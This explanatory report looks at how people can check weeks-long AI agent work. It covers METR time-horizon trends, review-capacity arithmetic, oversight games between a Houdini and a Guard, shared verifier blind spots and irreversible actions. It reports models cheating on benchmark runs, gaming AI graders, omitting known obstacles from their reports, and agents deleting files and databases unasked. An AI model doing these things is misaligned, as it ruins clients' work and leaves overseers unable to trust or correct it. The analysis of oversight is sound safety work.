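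The timing of the checks also matters. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combined existing desktop tasks into chains of two to four. In one version, the agent received the tasks one at a time, and a program scored each task as soon as the agent finished it, so a later task could undo an earlier one without affecting the earlier task's score. In the other version, the agent received all the tasks together, and the program checked them all at the end. Three of the four models completed more chains when they received the tasks one at a time, although no model completed more than 31% in either version. Some of that advantage could come from the earlier scoring rather than better work.

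A wrong overall plan is harder to catch, because every part can do exactly what the plan says. The strategy in the Towers of Hanoi experiment works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the system could follow it without a mistake, pass every vote and still finish with the tower on the wrong peg. In the migration, the plan might be to copy all the orders on Saturday and switch to the new database on Sunday. If the old database keeps accepting orders in between, both parts can pass their checks and the company will still lose a day's orders.

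The client can reduce this risk by reviewing the plan, like any other part, before the work starts. The 2023 debate protocol can include this step by requiring Alice to justify her plan as well as carry it out, and letting Bob dispute any step of the justification. But Bob can object to the missing day only if he realizes that customers will still be placing orders.

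## What do trends in task length mean for AI oversight of weeks-long work?

Agents don't yet complete half of tasks as long as the 160-hour migration, but they may within about a year. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week by the time of the November update from Kinniment and colleagues.

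### From one week to four

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal gives for the November update. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of METR's chart.

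A 160-hour horizon is ten times as long as a 16-hour one, or 3.3 doublings away. Counting from May 2026, that would take about 13 months at one doubling every 4 months and 23 months at one every 7. If the horizon was already 40 hours in November, only two doublings remain:

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in May 2026 | May 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
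| 40 hours in November 2026 | June 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that readers can learn nothing about reliable performance from a graph with such a low bar. If the 80% horizon stays about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it will reach 160 hours 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is 9 months later at the faster rate and 16 months later at the slower one.

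Even an 80% success rate is too low for a client who wants to stop checking. Epoch AI, a research institute, extended METR's curve to a 99% success rate and got a horizon about a hundredth as long as the 50% one. By that estimate, an agent that completed half of all 160-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about an hour and a half. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and METR doesn't have enough tasks to test it. But the estimate suggests that month-long jobs will still need checking well after agents can often finish them.

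### Why the projection may fail

*METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in task length in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't keep up that pace once it is a large part. If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

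Growth could also speed up, because companies use AI agents to develop better ones. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

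Fithian calculates that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that horizons grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the easier range. Later growth was faster even though the increases were harder to achieve, which makes the recent acceleration more impressive. However, it doesn't show how hard it will be to go from 16 to 160 hours.

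The biggest doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would be 20 months behind the benchmarks even if both horizons doubled every 4 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

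OpenAI's figures look better at a 50% success rate. OpenAI reports that estimated success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the middle of each band suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This is a crude estimate from four numbers, but it suggests that agents are getting better at long real tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. If so, a client would receive more long pieces of work that might be right, and would have to check them all.

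AI may also improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the acceleration it found, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Reinforcement learning requires judging each attempt, and those tasks have no easy way to judge attempts accurately.

### Measuring long tasks already depends on verification

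Only 5 of METR's 228 earlier tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one faulty test among them would change a model's measured success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but as Lee points out, the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the tenfold increase from 16 to 160 hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. At one doubling every 4 months, that difference is about 18 months of progress. Adding more tasks would narrow the statistical margin of error, but someone would still have to find the runs with cheating and decide how to score each one.

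Checking can also show that apparent progress isn't real. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The score was a measured time, which is about as clear as a research score can be. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress until careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that a person needs 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement.

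Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of the open-ended tasks in the November update. Such tasks make a benchmark more realistic, but they also make its results depend on the human scorers' judgment.

The finding about Anthropic's progress is hard for outsiders to verify. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, which it said was proprietary and could help competitors. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees in informal polls estimated their own speedup from the latest model at as much as 12 times, and that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

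### A team with a fixed number of review hours

Suppose a company has 100 hours a month for human review, and its agents complete 100 eight-hour tasks in that month. If each task takes an hour to check, people can check all of them. Now suppose the agents move on to longer tasks, and the time to check each one, V, depends on its length, H, according to the formula V = c × H^a, where c and a are constants.

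What happens next depends on how much work the company gives its agents as well as on the exponent. The company might keep assigning 100 tasks a month, so that the total amount of work grows. Or it might keep the total at 800 hours, which is only five tasks of 160 hours. The table shows the share that people could still check in full:

| Exponent a | 100 tasks of 40 hours | 100 tasks of 160 hours | 5 tasks of 160 hours |
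|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 12% | 2% | 41% |

If the company keeps assigning 100 tasks, AI verifiers have to take over 78 to 98% of the checking by the time the tasks reach 160 hours. If the total amount of work stays fixed instead, and the exponent a is 0.5, people would have more than three quarters of their review time left over. Longer tasks alone therefore require a company to hand checking over to AI only if a is above 1, and the pressure to do so comes mainly from using agents to do more work.

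By the same formula, if task length doubles every D months and the number of tasks stays the same, the hours of checking double every D/a months, where a is the exponent. If task length doubles every 4 months, a review team would have to double every 8 months with an exponent of 0.5, every 4 months with an exponent of 1, and about every 3 months with an exponent of 1.3. Few companies could hire that fast, and they would also have to find people able to judge the work.

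Software teams already have more work to review. In a study of 802 developers using AI tools, they opened pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) at 2.09 times the baseline rate (He et al., July 2026). The share merged and the share later reverted (undone) both stayed flat. This is encouraging, since a large fall in quality would probably have changed one of the two rates. But with twice as many pull requests, flat rates still mean about twice as many merges to review and twice as many reverts. If reviewers' hours hadn't changed, each pull request would have received less than half as much of their time.

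A flat revert rate can also hide faults, because it counts only changes that somebody found bad enough to undo. The Bun team fixed its 19 known regressions and kept the port, so a revert rate would have counted none of them. Other faults may appear only after a study ends.

People can spend the hours they have checking the AI verifiers. Suppose the company has 100 tasks of 160 hours a month and an exponent of 1, so people can fully check five. They pick five at random from those the AI verifier accepted. If the verifier is careless and 10% of the work it accepts is bad, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one bad task in a month and a 96% chance in six months. But by then the company may well have switched to a new agent or verifier, and the old results may not apply.

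### Do verifiers improve as fast as agents?

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check stays reliable as a model improves, so verifiers have to improve along with the agents they check. A company that builds a stronger agent can also use it as a verifier, and the strongest models were usually the best verifiers in the tests of mathematics and whole repositories. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models also make errors that are harder to catch, so a verifier can improve and still fall behind the agents it checks.

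*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure which of the two improves faster. It treats oversight as a game between two AI models: the *Houdini*, which tries to evade oversight, and the *Guard*, typically the less capable model, which tries to stop it. The researchers used four games: Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies; Debate; Backdoor Code, in which the Houdini hides a deliberate weakness in a program; and Wargames. Models played both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

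From these results they calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_H is the Houdini's rating and E_G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 24% of the time if the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

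Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a role with its general ability, also expressed as an Elo rating, and fitted a line with three parts. At low general ability, models play the role badly and small improvements don't help. Above a certain level, the role rating rises in a straight line until the model has mastered the role and further ability makes no difference.

The slope of the middle part can differ between the Guard and the Houdini, and that difference determines whether oversight keeps up. As an invented example, suppose the Guard's rating rises by half a point for each point of general ability, and the Houdini's rises by a full point. If they start level and both gain 400 points of general ability, the Houdini ends up 200 points ahead, and the Guard's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. If the slopes were reversed, the Guard's chance would rise to 76%.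 The Guard's rating rises in both cases, so better verifiers alone don't show that oversight is improving.

A company could also build a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Smaller gaps in strength between models make each match easier for the Guard, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose the rules of a game give the Guard a 400-point advantage and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed is 52%.

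Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate but only 9.4 to 13.5% in the other three games. Differences this large suggest that the way a check is set up matters as much as the verifier's capability.

The games only partly resemble long agent work. Backdoor Code comes closest, since a reviewer of the migration might also have to find a hidden weakness in a program. But each game ends with a known winner, while a client may never learn that a verifier accepted bad work. Many faults in agents' work are honest mistakes, which should be easier to find than the deceptions of a Houdini that is always trying to win. A real Guard could also ask for tests or refuse work it can't follow. However, a project that takes weeks has far more places to hide something. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how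 often oversight of a month-long job would fail, but the slopes are worth measuring on such jobs.

### Shared blind spots

An Elo rating also assumes that one number describes a Guard's skill against every model. A Guard checking the work of an agent built from the same model may do worse than its rating suggests, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent does bad work on 10% of tasks and the verifier misses 10% of bad work. If the verifier is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake, it accepts bad work on 1% of all tasks. Now suppose half of the bad work comes from a misunderstanding that the verifier shares, so it accepts all of that half. If it still misses 10% of the rest, it accepts bad work on 5.5% of all tasks.

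Adding a second verifier with the same blind spot would lower the share only from 5.5% to 5.05%, assuming the two verifiers' other misses are independent. Cutting the first verifier's other misses to a tenth would have the same effect. A weaker verifier without that blind spot could help far more. If it missed 40% of all bad work and the company rejected anything that either verifier rejected, the share would fall to 2.2%.

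Some shared blind spots come from missing information. Epoch AI gives the example of emails that an AI model can't answer because it lacks the recipient's schedule or a record of what two people said in an earlier conversation. A verifier that receives the same files as the agent lacks this information too, however capable it is. In the migration, the agent and its verifier might both miss that the accounting department runs its own program on the old database every quarter, even though someone at the company could quickly tell them.

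Training an agent to satisfy an AI judge can leave it making the mistakes that the judge misses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what we would expect from such training.

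Verifiers also lose information when an agent's reports become less complete. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A verifier that starts from such a report would have less reason to check the work those obstacles affected. OpenAI's researchers already have to watch for work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that such work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

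Checking the work with a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap in mistakes, although models trained on similar data can still make the same ones. Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is safer. For example, a test that compares the old and new databases can catch a misunderstanding shared by every AI model involved, as long as the person who chose the comparison didn't share it.

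### Work that can wait for a check and work that can't

Companies can use an agent's work before they have checked all of it. The Bun team could leave much of its checking until after the merge because developers can change software after release. Faults found late take more work to repair if later work depends on them, but the team can still repair them.

How long a check can wait depends on how long the change stays easy to undo. If the company keeps its old database for a month after the migration, an engineer who finds a fault on the first morning can switch back. Two weeks later, thousands of new orders exist only in the new database, and the engineer would have to move them before switching back. Once the company deletes the old database, the engineer can't switch back at all.

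A review backlog can outlast that period. In the example with 100 tasks of 160 hours a month and an exponent of 1, the agents' work needs 2,000 hours of checking each month, and people have 100 hours to do it. The backlog from one month alone would take another 19 months to clear. Much of the work would become hard to undo before anyone checked it, even if all of it was reversible at first.

Other actions have to be checked before they take effect. An agent can't take back an email to every customer, recover data after deleting the only copy, or make outsiders forget records that it exposed. Scarce human attention does the most good on these actions. Suppose a run has 20,000 steps, 40 of which can't be undone. At five minutes each, a person could review those 40 in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Reading all 20,000 steps at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours.

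Those five minutes may not be enough if an action depends on earlier work. Deleting the old database is safe only if the transfer was complete and every program works with the new one. The person approving the deletion needs the results of checks on both, so a single approval at the end can require most of the checking that the whole job needs.

Someone also has to recognize which actions are irreversible. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents deleted files and destroyed databases without being asked, so a client can't rely on the agent to stop and request approval. Withholding the agent's permission to delete data or contact customers is safer, because it can then only request those actions. But the agent may wait overnight for an answer, and a team that wants to avoid the delay will be tempted to approve requests without reading them.

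Companies can make some irreversible actions reversible. They can keep deleted files in a separate store for 30 days, hold outgoing emails as drafts, or send 1% of orders through a new database before the rest. These measures give a slow reviewer more time, but they don't work for leaked data, because the harm is done as soon as somebody copies it.

METR's time horizons are weak evidence of how agents handle actions that are hard to undo. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR acknowledging that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. In most of them, an agent that breaks something can often repair it and still succeed. The same agent's horizon could be much shorter on a live system, where one wrong deletion can ruin the job.
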